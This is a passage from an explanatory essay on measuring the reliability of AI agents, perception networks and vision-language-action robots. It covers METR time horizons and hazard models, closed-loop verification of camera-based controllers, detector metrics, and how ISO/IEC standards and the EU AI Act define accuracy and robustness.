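| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
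| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The predictability component is the Brier score alone, because that score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service test, where they kept only 26 of the 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also had another model reword each task in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed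 the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

Reliability rose much less than accuracy over the two years, improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Unexpectedly, most agents coped well with broken tools but some were sensitive to rewording. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

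A score can depend a lot on the benchmark. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks from τ-bench, the agents' calibration scores rose. An agent that solves a task and is rightly confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

The number of runs matters too. The outcome metric is the consistency score (2p − 1)², which gives 0.04 to an agent with a 60% chance of solving every task. But p is the true success rate, and five runs give only a rough estimate of it. Such an agent will sometimes succeed five times in a row by luck and look perfectly consistent. On average, K runs turn a true score C into

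C + (1 − C)/K,

so with five runs this agent would score about 0.23. This doesn't make the comparison between the 15 models unfair, since all had five runs. It does mean that a score from five runs isn't comparable with one from twenty.

The metrics are meant to be independent of accuracy, but this also lets an agent that fails almost every task get a perfect score. An agent that always solved the same single GAIA task, always failed the other 164 in the same way, and correctly predicted which it would solve would get an overall reliability score of 1 with an accuracy of 0.6%. The reliability score is therefore useful only alongside the accuracy.

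The separation from accuracy is also incomplete in another way. If an agent solves 60% of tasks and reports 60% confidence every time, its Brier score is 0.76. If it solves 90% and reports 90%, the score rises to 0.91, although its confidence is no better at distinguishing failures from successes. For agents that already solve most tasks, higher accuracy alone should raise the total, which makes the small gains more striking.

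### Why safety stays out of the total

Rabanser and colleagues define the safety score as

1 − P(violation) × (average severity of a violation),

with a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They leave it out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. Take an agent that behaves well in 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Its safety score is 0.99. If its other three dimensions averaged 0.80, including safety would raise its total to 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues would instead treat safety as a hard constraint that an agent has to meet whatever its other scores.

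The safety score has the same problem. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99, but few companies would consider it as dangerous as the one that causes catastrophes. The sample is small too, with five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks. Even if all 130 runs were independent and free of serious violations, they would show only that the rate of such violations is below about 2.3%. Another language model judges the violations, and Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation.

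### Two objections and a concession

Rabanser and colleagues anticipate the objection that a separate measure of reliability is unnecessary because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy must be consistent, but reply that current agents are far from that accuracy and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

The reply is convincing for general-purpose agents and less so for an agent with one fixed job. If accuracy on that job reaches 99%, average outcome consistency is at least 0.96, so measuring it adds little. But high accuracy under normal conditions doesn't show how the agent responds to a reworded request.

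The other objection is that some of the dimensions aren't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but not very helpful. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weights or drop a dimension. This answers the objection, but an agent then no longer has a single score, because the score depends on those choices. Suppose that agent A scores 0.9 for consistency, 0.8 for robustness and 0.7 for predictability, and agent B scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95. B wins with equal weights, by 0.82 to 0.80. If consistency counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, A wins by 0.83 to 0.76.

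They also concede that their scheme measures reliability without defining it. After reviewers' comments, they considered saying so in the paper's title, but kept the original because other researchers were already citing it. They argue that measurement can come before definition, as it did in software engineering, where people counted defects before anyone had a mature theory of reliability.

Plex, a 2022 project by researchers at Google, treated reliability as a combination of handling uncertainty, coping with unfamiliar data and adapting to new tasks from few examples. It tested image and language models on ten types of task with 40 datasets. Unlike Rabanser and colleagues, it measured adaptation but not the harm done by failures. Two composite scores can therefore differ for the same model without either being wrong.

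A later proposal, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), uses a profile with four axes and minimum standards, on the grounds that an agent's reliability depends on factors such as its autonomy and what it is authorized to do. The profile also lists the changes that would make it invalid. Its designers have not yet tested it on real deployments.

### A half-life for AI agents

None of these scores includes the "stated period" of the engineering definition. One way to restore it starts with the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent succeeds on half of its attempts.

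Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of this human time. Success then declines with task length like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50% horizon h is the half-life. The probability of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

and the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would reach 80% on tasks of 19 minutes and 99% on tasks of 52 seconds. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of steps, and a failure at any step ends the attempt.

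METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty and that agents usually work several times faster than the experts, so the period in this model isn't clock time.

The model fits only roughly. It predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR's 2025 measurements put it at a quarter to a sixth. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve,

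S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k),

which is the half-life model when k = 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every agent and mostly near 0.6, which suggests that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. METR itself uses a log-logistic curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). The table compares the three for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
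| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Log-logistic, with METR's ratio of 4 to 6 | 10 to 15 minutes | 9 to 36 seconds |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves fit the data about equally well, but in the comparison Ord discusses, their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. He calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Since May 2026, METR has also warned that its tests can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

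### Does the risk really fall during a task?

The risk of failure may only appear to fall over time because easy and hard tasks are mixed together. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the rest. It completes 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. The risk of failure therefore seems to be 55% in the first hour and only 21% in the second for runs that survive the first, although the risk is constant within each task. The agent fails most of the hard tasks in the first hour, so most of the runs that continue into the second are on easy tasks.

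METR's data contain such a mixture. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six of METR's runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been equally likely to succeed or fail, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six on only about one task in 64.

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates at different task lengths can't show that the risk falls within a task. A log-logistic curve with β of at most 1 is consistent with a constant risk in every task, or with a rising one. Repeated runs provide more information. If the risk is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task does, however much the tasks vary in difficulty. If both succeed more often than that, the risk rises. In METR's data, Zhao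 found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model, and signs of a rising risk for several of the strongest.

This test works only if the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. To check this, Ruiqi Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple calculations in which each step used the previous result. The model got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the chain ended there, but in only 72% when the same chain continued to 48 steps. With a second model and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the difference was 32 percentage points. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The tasks were artificial, and nobody has shown that the same effect occurs in METR's tasks. If it does, success rates for whole tasks aren't enough to determine how the risk of failure changes during a task.

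The half-life also depends on the kind of work. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on tasks of increasing length and found that the structure of the task affected how fast success declined almost as much as the choice of model did. Success fell fastest on a cipher task, where one early mistake makes every later step wrong. An agent's half-life for a particular job therefore has to be measured on similar work, and for a mixture of jobs the user again has to weight each result by how often that job occurs.

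## Does a reliable network make a reliable system?

The proofs for controllers assumed that the controller receives the machine's correct state. In many machines, a second network has to estimate that state from camera images, and any errors in its estimates are passed to the controller. The accuracy this second network needs depends on how the rest of the machine responds to its errors.

### A camera in the loop

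Take the balancing machine with k = 2 and a disturbance d of up to 0.5, which always stays in its safe set (tilts between −1 and 1) if it reads its tilt exactly. Suppose that a camera misreads the tilt x by v, so the controller responds with −2(x + v). The tilt then changes at the rate

dx/dt = x − 2(x + v) + d = −x − 2v + d.

At x = 1, the worst rate is −1 + 2|v| + 0.5. This is at most zero when |v| ≤ 0.25, so a camera with errors of at most 0.25 keeps the machine safe indefinitely.

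Whether a larger error is dangerous depends on how long it lasts. With v = −0.4 and d = 0.5, the tilt approaches 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, and a machine that starts upright leaves the safe set after about 1.5 seconds. If the same error lasts only 0.1 seconds, it tilts an upright machine by about 0.12.

Suppose the camera now takes ten pictures a second and misreads one in ten by −0.4, while the disturbance stays at 0.5. The tilt never exceeds about 0.62 if the errors are evenly spaced, but the machine leaves the safe set if ten errors come in a row. The camera reads 90% of the pictures correctly in both cases. If errors were independent, a run of ten would occur about once in 35 years, but a low sun or a dirty lens can spoil many pictures in a row.

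Late readings are also dangerous. Even with no disturbance and perfectly accurate readings, a delay of more than about 0.6 seconds makes this machine swing further and further from upright. Replacing a fast network with a slower, more accurate one could therefore make the machine less safe.

Simulated driving shows a similar pattern. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car that follows another vehicle but sometimes fails to detect it. The share of runs without a collision rose with the frequency of detection up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect than their frequency.

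This complicates a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. *The missing link* (2021) points out that a perception network makes errors in individual frames, but the hazard comes from a sequence of errors. For example, a car that repeatedly misplaces an oncoming vehicle may misjudge that vehicle's speed and turn left in front of it. The safety case therefore needs a formula that uses the probabilities of single-frame errors to bound the probability of the dangerous sequence. The formula may have to change with conditions such as rain, which can make successive errors more closely related.

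### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera image, and a controller steers accordingly. Nobody has a formula for the images the camera will produce, so in their analysis they replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often TaxiNet gives each estimate for each true position and heading, based on 11,108 images. TaxiNet chose the right one of five position categories in 62% of the images and the right one of three heading categories in 70%.

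Those are poor scores for a classifier, but the controller gets a new image at every step and can often correct an earlier mistake. In the model, an aircraft that starts straight on the centre line has to make two wrong turns in the same direction before it exceeds the 35-degree limit. Based on the published probabilities, the chance of this happening in the first two steps is about 1%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that successive images are independent. If TaxiNet always repeated its first reading at the second step, the chance would be about 39%.

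Another test added a guard that rejects an image when TaxiNet's internal values match a pattern associated with errors. The guard rejected 18% of the images, and the system takes another picture after each rejection. On the remaining images, heading accuracy rose only from 70% to 76%, but the chance of turning too far in the first two steps fell from about 1% to 0.4%. Most of that improvement came from reducing one kind of mistake. TaxiNet reads an aircraft that is heading right as heading left in 10.7% of images without the guard and 4.8% with it, and this mistake makes the controller turn the aircraft further right.

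An engineer can also look directly for failures of the whole system. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) searched for them in a flight simulator and used the results to retrain the network, which eliminated several.

### Proofs that include the camera

A worst-case proof needs a description of every image the camera might produce. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a generative model to provide this description for an emergency braking system. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance to an obstacle from an image and another sets the brakes. The generative model generates the camera's view at any distance under a range of physical conditions, such as lighting. The proof therefore involves all three kinds of network,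 and it holds only if the generated images are realistic.

The conditions may change in any way from one step to the next, so the proof also covers long runs of similar errors. Akinwande and colleagues divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to prove for each that the car stops in time. The table compares their results with those of an earlier method by Cai and colleagues.

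| Images | Method | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A cell counts as unsafe if even one simulated run from it fails, so an unsafe cell may also contain safe starting states. Nearly all the undecided colour cells were ones the program had not yet analysed.

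The most accurate perception network was the hardest to verify. In about ten hours of computing, the program proved 120 cells safe for a small network with an average distance error of 0.38 metres, but only 10 for a larger one with an error of 0.17 metres. An engineer may therefore have to choose between better perception and a proof that covers more cells. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the generative model on simulated images and that there is no formal guarantee that it matches a real camera.

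### Which detection errors matter?

Most self-driving cars use an object detector, a network that finds nearby vehicles and pedestrians and draws a box around each. The standard score, average precision, reflects how many real objects the detector finds and how many of its detections are real. It gives a false detection of a car directly ahead the same weight as one 30 metres behind.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by its effect on driving. They trained a planning network on about 1.2 million recorded trajectories to predict where a car will go, given the objects around it. Their score, PKL, adds up

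D( p(position | true objects) ‖ p(position | detected objects) )

over the next few seconds, where D measures how much the second distribution differs from the first. A perfect detector scores zero. A missed car in a distant car park hardly changes the score, whereas a phantom car directly ahead makes the planner expect to stop and changes it a lot.

To compare PKL with a standard score, the researchers created pairs of flawed detections that the two scores ranked in opposite orders, then asked people which detection in each pair was more dangerous. In 730 responses, people agreed with PKL 79% of the time. The responses measure perceived danger, and some people's comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

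Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested scores of this kind by putting 16 detectors into the same simulated car and having it drive 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres with each one. The table shows how closely each score correlated with the driving results, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

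| Score for the detector | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned route | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change in the route's end point | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The nuScenes score adds errors in position, size, heading and speed to a form of average precision. The last two scores, which depend on a planner, did worse than average precision. Schreier and colleagues didn't test PKL itself, and all 16 cars used the same planner, so another planner might change the order. Giving more weight to nearby objects raised average precision's correlation with collisions to 0.955. It lowered the correlation with the driving score, because the weighting favours cautious cars that complete less of the route.

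Average precision also agrees fairly well with scores designed for safety. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses a score that penalises a detector for missing objects the car could hit. This score and average precision ranked the paper's four bird's-eye evaluations in the same order, but two evaluations with average precisions of 0.43 and 0.50 had safety scores of 0.19 and 0.47. *EPSM* (2025) found that its safety score usually agreed with standard measures, though not in some scenes. Standard accuracy measures therefore seem adequate for a rough ranking of detectors, but they don't show how safe any of them is.

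Driving performance is harder to predict when a network turns sensor data directly into a driving plan. The usual test compares the network's choices with an expert's on recorded data, so its mistakes don't affect what it sees next. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared such tests with simulated driving for 82 variants of a network. Two error measures recommended by earlier research had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. Giving more weight to errors where the network was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69.

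### From pixel values to obstacles

Proofs about a network concern lists of numbers, whereas a safety requirement concerns cars and obstacles. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference the embedding gap. To close it, they divide the proof into three steps:

1. The network f has a property of its numerical inputs and outputs.
2. Any network with this property gives correct answers about the real problem once a program converts objects into its inputs and its outputs back into answers.
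3. Any component that gives such answers makes the whole program satisfy its requirement.

For the emergency brake, the first step could show that the output is between 0.29 and 0.31 for a certain range of pixel values. If an output of 1 stands for 100 metres, the second step would conclude that the system estimates the distance to an obstacle 30 metres away to within one metre. The third would show that a car with this information stops in time. If a programmer multiplies the output by 150 instead of 100, the car treats the obstacle as about 45 metres away. The proof in the first step is still valid, but the car may crash.

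With a camera, the second step is the hardest, because it requires defining which lists of pixel values show an obstacle 30 metres away. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does this for a landing aircraft by adding a model of the camera's view of the runway to the network. This turns the question of whether the landing is safe into several robustness questions that existing verifiers can answer.

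Cordeiro and colleagues know of only one programming language, Vehicle, that lets users specify the conversions and use the result in a proof about the larger program. The conversions can also affect ordinary accuracy. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6% difference in accuracy when researchers considered the whole image recognition process, including camera noise and image processing.

### One network for all three jobs

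A vision-language-action (VLA) model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. It has to recognise objects, follow a rule and control a machine in a closed loop. Some VLA models also generate these movements by diffusion.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLA models on simulated tabletop tasks and then changed one aspect at a time. The table gives the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and π₀, and the average for all ten models.

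| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ | Average of ten | Sense of reliability tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 90.6% | – |
| Camera position or angle | 59.7% | 15.8% | 28.5% | Perception |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 61.0% | Perception |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 67.5% | Perception |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 50.8% | Perception |
| Arm's starting position | 37.2% | 6.6% | 30.5% | Control |
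| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 65.3% | Rule compliance |
| Layout of the objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | 60.9% | Perception and control |

The four changes labelled "perception" alter only the image, and the correct movement stays the same. A new starting position tests whether the arm can reach its goal from another state, as in control. Rewording tests whether the model still follows the same rule. Moving the target tests whether the model can find it and whether the arm can reach it.

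Some of the camera changes were large, up to twice the original distance or well around the scene, but the drops still suggest that the models depend heavily on familiar viewpoints. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) attributes this to training on flat images without information about where the camera is. Newer models don't necessarily do better. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that its model, w²VLA, lost 0.5 points under image noise and 1.6 under new lighting, but fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved.

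A second camera can hide this weakness. OpenVLA-OFT also has a camera on the robot's wrist, which the test didn't move. A version without the wrist camera fell to 16.8% under camera changes. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore blocks that camera in its tests, so its success rates can't be compared with those from tests that leave it on.

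The results for wording are also misleading. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. A model that ignores its instructions is perfectly robust to rewording, but it follows an instruction only when the instruction matches what it would have done anyway.

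Results for single changes don't show how a model performs under several at once. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and consistently found lower success rates than would be expected if the effects were independent.

Improving reliability in one sense may do little to improve it in another. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions. Its success rate with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its success rate with a changed starting position rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

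### An order that the robot cannot safely obey

Suppose a warehouse robot may move at no more than 0.25 metres a second near people, and a worker tells it to carry a box five metres in ten seconds, which requires 0.5 metres a second. If the robot obeys, it breaks the safety limit. If it keeps to the limit, it covers only half the distance in that time. Rule compliance and safety conflict here, and more training can't make the robot satisfy both.

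The system's designers have to decide which requirement takes priority. If they choose safety, a program can slow the system whenever someone is near, but a test of rule compliance would then count the resulting late delivery as a failure. They could remove the conflict between the written requirements by changing the rule to excuse a delay when a person is close by.

The robot still has to detect the person. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) separates perception errors that make an unsafe situation look safe from those that make a safe one look unsafe. If the warehouse robot misses a person, it obeys the order and breaks the limit. If it detects someone who isn't there, it delivers the box late. Making the detector more sensitive reduces missed people but usually increases false detections, so the designers must decide how much a late box matters compared with an injury when they choose its settings.

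### Certify the part or the whole?

One response is to call only complete systems reliable. The balancing machine supports this view. For a general k, the largest camera error it can tolerate is

|v| ≤ 1 − 1.5/k.

A camera with errors of up to 0.4 is unsafe with k = 2 but safe with k = 2.5, so the camera can't be called safe or unsafe on its own. Similarly, the Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its legs and software both worked as designed.

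How much a component matters also depends on the rest of the system. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) found that failures of a simulated car's driving policy affected its accident risk far more than perception failures did. But it assumed that perception rarely fails. A better detector would add little safety under that assumption, but could add a lot in a car whose existing detector is poor.

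The practical argument against this view is that if only complete systems could be reliable, nobody could certify a camera or a detector before installing it, and a supplier couldn't reuse evidence from one machine in another. Replacing any part would mean testing the whole system again. Akinwande and colleagues needed over 1,000 processor hours to verify one combination of perception network, controller and car, and a manufacturer might have dozens of combinations.

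One compromise is to certify a component against a stated limit. The supplier could prove that the camera's error never exceeds 0.25, and the machine's builder could prove that errors up to that size are harmless when k = 2. Another camera with the same guarantee could then replace the first without a new proof for the machine.

Dong and colleagues take a similar approach with probabilities. They start with a safety target for the whole system, identify the hazards, and use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to derive a requirement for each part. Suppose a car hits an obstacle only if both its camera and its radar miss it, and the target is one collision in 10,000 encounters. If the two fail independently, each is allowed to miss one obstacle in 100. But if heavy rain causes every failure of both sensors, they could fail together in one encounter in 100, a hundred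 times the target, even though each meets its own requirement.

A limit on error size alone can also be too strict. A limit of 0.25 rules out a camera with occasional errors of 0.4 that last a tenth of a second, although the balancing machine can tolerate them. A better specification would also limit how long errors last and how often they occur.

This compromise requires an interface where one part passes another an output whose error an engineer can measure, such as an estimated tilt or distance. Many VLA models have no such interface because they turn images and instructions directly into movements, so the case for judging only the complete system is much stronger for them. But designers can add one. In w²VLA, a separate planner translates the instruction into a named skill and object, and the part that moves the arm never receives the original wording. An engineer could test the translation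 separately and reuse the planner with another arm that has the same skills.

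## Do technical standards and laws agree on a definition?

Technical standards and laws give "accurate" and "robust" different meanings, and most of them let the developer decide what counts as a pass. This matters to a supplier who certifies a camera for another company's machine, because both companies need to understand the terms in the same way. It also matters in Europe, where the AI Act will require the makers of high-risk AI systems to show that their products are accurate and robust.

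### The engineering definition, without the probability

TS 5723 (ISO/IEC, 2022), a vocabulary of trustworthiness published jointly by two international standards bodies, has two separate entries for reliability. According to its introduction, the committee kept several definitions of some terms for use in different domains. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US institute's AI Risk Management Framework, adopts one of the two reliability definitions, under which an item is reliable if it can "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions".

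This is the definition that engineers use for lamps, except that it describes reliability as an ability rather than a probability. It leaves the function, conditions and period to be specified, but doesn't call for a measure. NIST defines the conditions as those of expected use and allows the period to be the system's whole lifetime. NIST leaves metrics and thresholds to human judgment.

The words "without failure" are hard to apply to a classifier. A network that misreads one road sign in 210 would fail on most days, however useful it was. To call it reliable, a developer has to define failure more generously, for example as misreading the same sign in ten pictures in a row. The definition of reliability allows this, and would also allow a threshold of a hundred pictures.

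### Is robustness a part of reliability?

NIST treats robustness as a separate property, the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". These circumstances include unanticipated uses, where NIST also wants the system to keep potential harm to people low.

ISO/IEC 25059, a catalogue of the qualities an AI system can have, instead lists robustness under reliability, alongside availability and fault tolerance. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the draft of a second edition, defines robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain its functional correctness "under any circumstances". Functional correctness means giving correct results with the precision needed.

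The arrangement is odd because the part demands more than the whole. According to arc42's *ISO 25059*, a summary on a software quality website, the model defines reliability as performing specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period. A system could meet that definition without coping with "any circumstances". No classifier could cope with every circumstance, since thick enough fog hides any lorry. The drafters seem aware of this, as they add a note that machine learning systems don't usually give correct results in all observed circumstances. "Any" is probably best read as "any that the developer has listed", which again lets the developer choose the conditions.

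### The same words for different things

NIST once used "reliable" and "robust" differently. Its *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a draft for discussion, called a model reliable if its output is "insensitive to small changes in its input" and free from measurement bias. A model was robust if it also worked in settings beyond those of its training. The draft borrowed these meanings from the social sciences, where researchers ask whether a questionnaire measures what they intend and whether its results hold for other groups of people. NIST still compared reliability to a social-science concept in the first draft of the framework, and only later switched to the ISO/IEC definition.

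The table compares these terms with those in the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, a standard for testing neural networks.

| Property | NIST, 2021 | NIST, 2023 | ISO/IEC 24029-3 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output survives small random changes | Reliability | Robustness | Stability, a kind of robustness |
| Output survives deliberate attacks | Resilience or security | Security and resilience | In-domain robustness |
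| Performance holds in new settings | Robustness | Robustness | Out-of-domain robustness |
| System works for a stated period | No term | Reliability | No term |

A contract that requires only a "robust" classifier could therefore refer to any of the first three rows. "Controller" also has two meanings. In CEN's draft it is a person or other outside agent who takes control of the AI system, whereas in control engineering it can be the network itself.

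### A method with an empty threshold

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is specific to neural networks and much more practical. Part 2 covers proofs, and Part 3, a draft circulated in December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), covers statistical tests.

Developers first have to describe the domain, meaning the inputs the network is for, and the perturbations it should withstand. In the draft's example, a speech recogniser for the German of Germany has to handle cheap microphones and background voices, which are in its domain. Austrian German is outside it, but users may still want to know how well the system works there. A change in the mix of speakers, such as a larger share of men, also counts as a change of conditions, because it can alter the overall accuracy, as a foggier town did for the road-sign classifier.

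The tester can then measure how far performance drops under a perturbation, or count how often a specific change, such as swapping neighbouring letters in a text, alters the output when it shouldn't. The tester can also estimate the probability that a random perturbation causes a violation. In each case the network counts as robust if the result is below a threshold, which the developer has to set in advance and justify.

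The choice of threshold and perturbation can determine whether a network passes. Suppose a network passes if noise lowers its accuracy by no more than five percentage points, counting only images it labels correctly without noise. Among the CIFAR-10 networks from PRBench, strong noise lowers accuracy by about 50 points for the ordinary network and about four for the adversarially trained one, so only the adversarially trained network passes. Weak noise lowers accuracy by about two points for the ordinary network and less than one for the other, so both pass. All of these results would comply with the draft if the developer could justify the choice of threshold and noise.

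The ISO/IEC draft would also require tests of meaningful combinations of perturbations, and regular checks while the system is in use, done more often where the risk is higher. The draft treats consistently high confidence as a sign of robustness. This advice is weaker, because rescaling a classifier's scores can raise its confidence without changing any label.

### Article 15 and its missing standards

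Article 15 of the AI Act, "Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity", applies to high-risk systems, including those used for recruitment. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises it as requiring systems to operate reliably in normal and adverse conditions, resist manipulation, recover safely from failures and perform consistently throughout their lives. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025) explains robustness in the Act as performing reliably under various conditions. Both papers explain robustness in terms of reliability, whereas ISO/IEC 25059 treats robustness as part of reliability.

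The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but gives no figures, so a company cannot tell from it whether 97% accuracy is enough. The omission is reasonable, because no single error rate would suit both a program that sorts job applications and one that controls a lift. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) therefore calls for standards that take account of context.

Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. Under the Act, a system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the European Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and a second one that August. By October 2026, only a standard on companies' quality management had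 appeared.

The standards on accuracy and robustness are among the later ones. An earlier plan to cover both in one document still appears in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute (ISS, *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, 2025), but each now has its own. The German standards institute began work on the robustness standard on 4 August 2026, according to its project page (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*), and it gives the same date for accuracy. The cybersecurity standard, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is further ahead and went to national members for comment in May. To save time, CEN and CENELEC have allowed drafts to skip the final vote if the first one is positive, according to the European trade union confederation's newsletter (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025).

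The delay is one reason the EU postponed the duties themselves in mid-2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Raposo (2026) objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment only delayed the excessive demands on high-risk systems.

The new standards may not settle what is "appropriate" either. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy standard as applying to organisations in any sector, so the standard is unlikely to set minimum accuracy levels for particular tasks.

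### A rule for one manoeuvre

Rules for road vehicles start with the job. UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. The first version allowed them only at up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Within these conditions it specifies what the car must do in particular events. If a slower vehicle cuts in, for instance, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

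v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time margin needed to brake at 6 metres per second squared, and 0.35 seconds is an allowance for reacting. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

With a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. A car that hits a vehicle cutting in 15 metres ahead fails, but this rule doesn't count the collision as a failure if the gap was 8 metres. The regulation sets the function, the conditions and the pass mark without mentioning neural networks, so it applies to any software. But it applies only to the complete car, so a company that supplies the camera network still has to work out how accurate the network must be.

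The AI Act leaves cars and civil aircraft to sector rules of this kind. Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly, but the Commission must take its requirements into account when it writes new rules for them.

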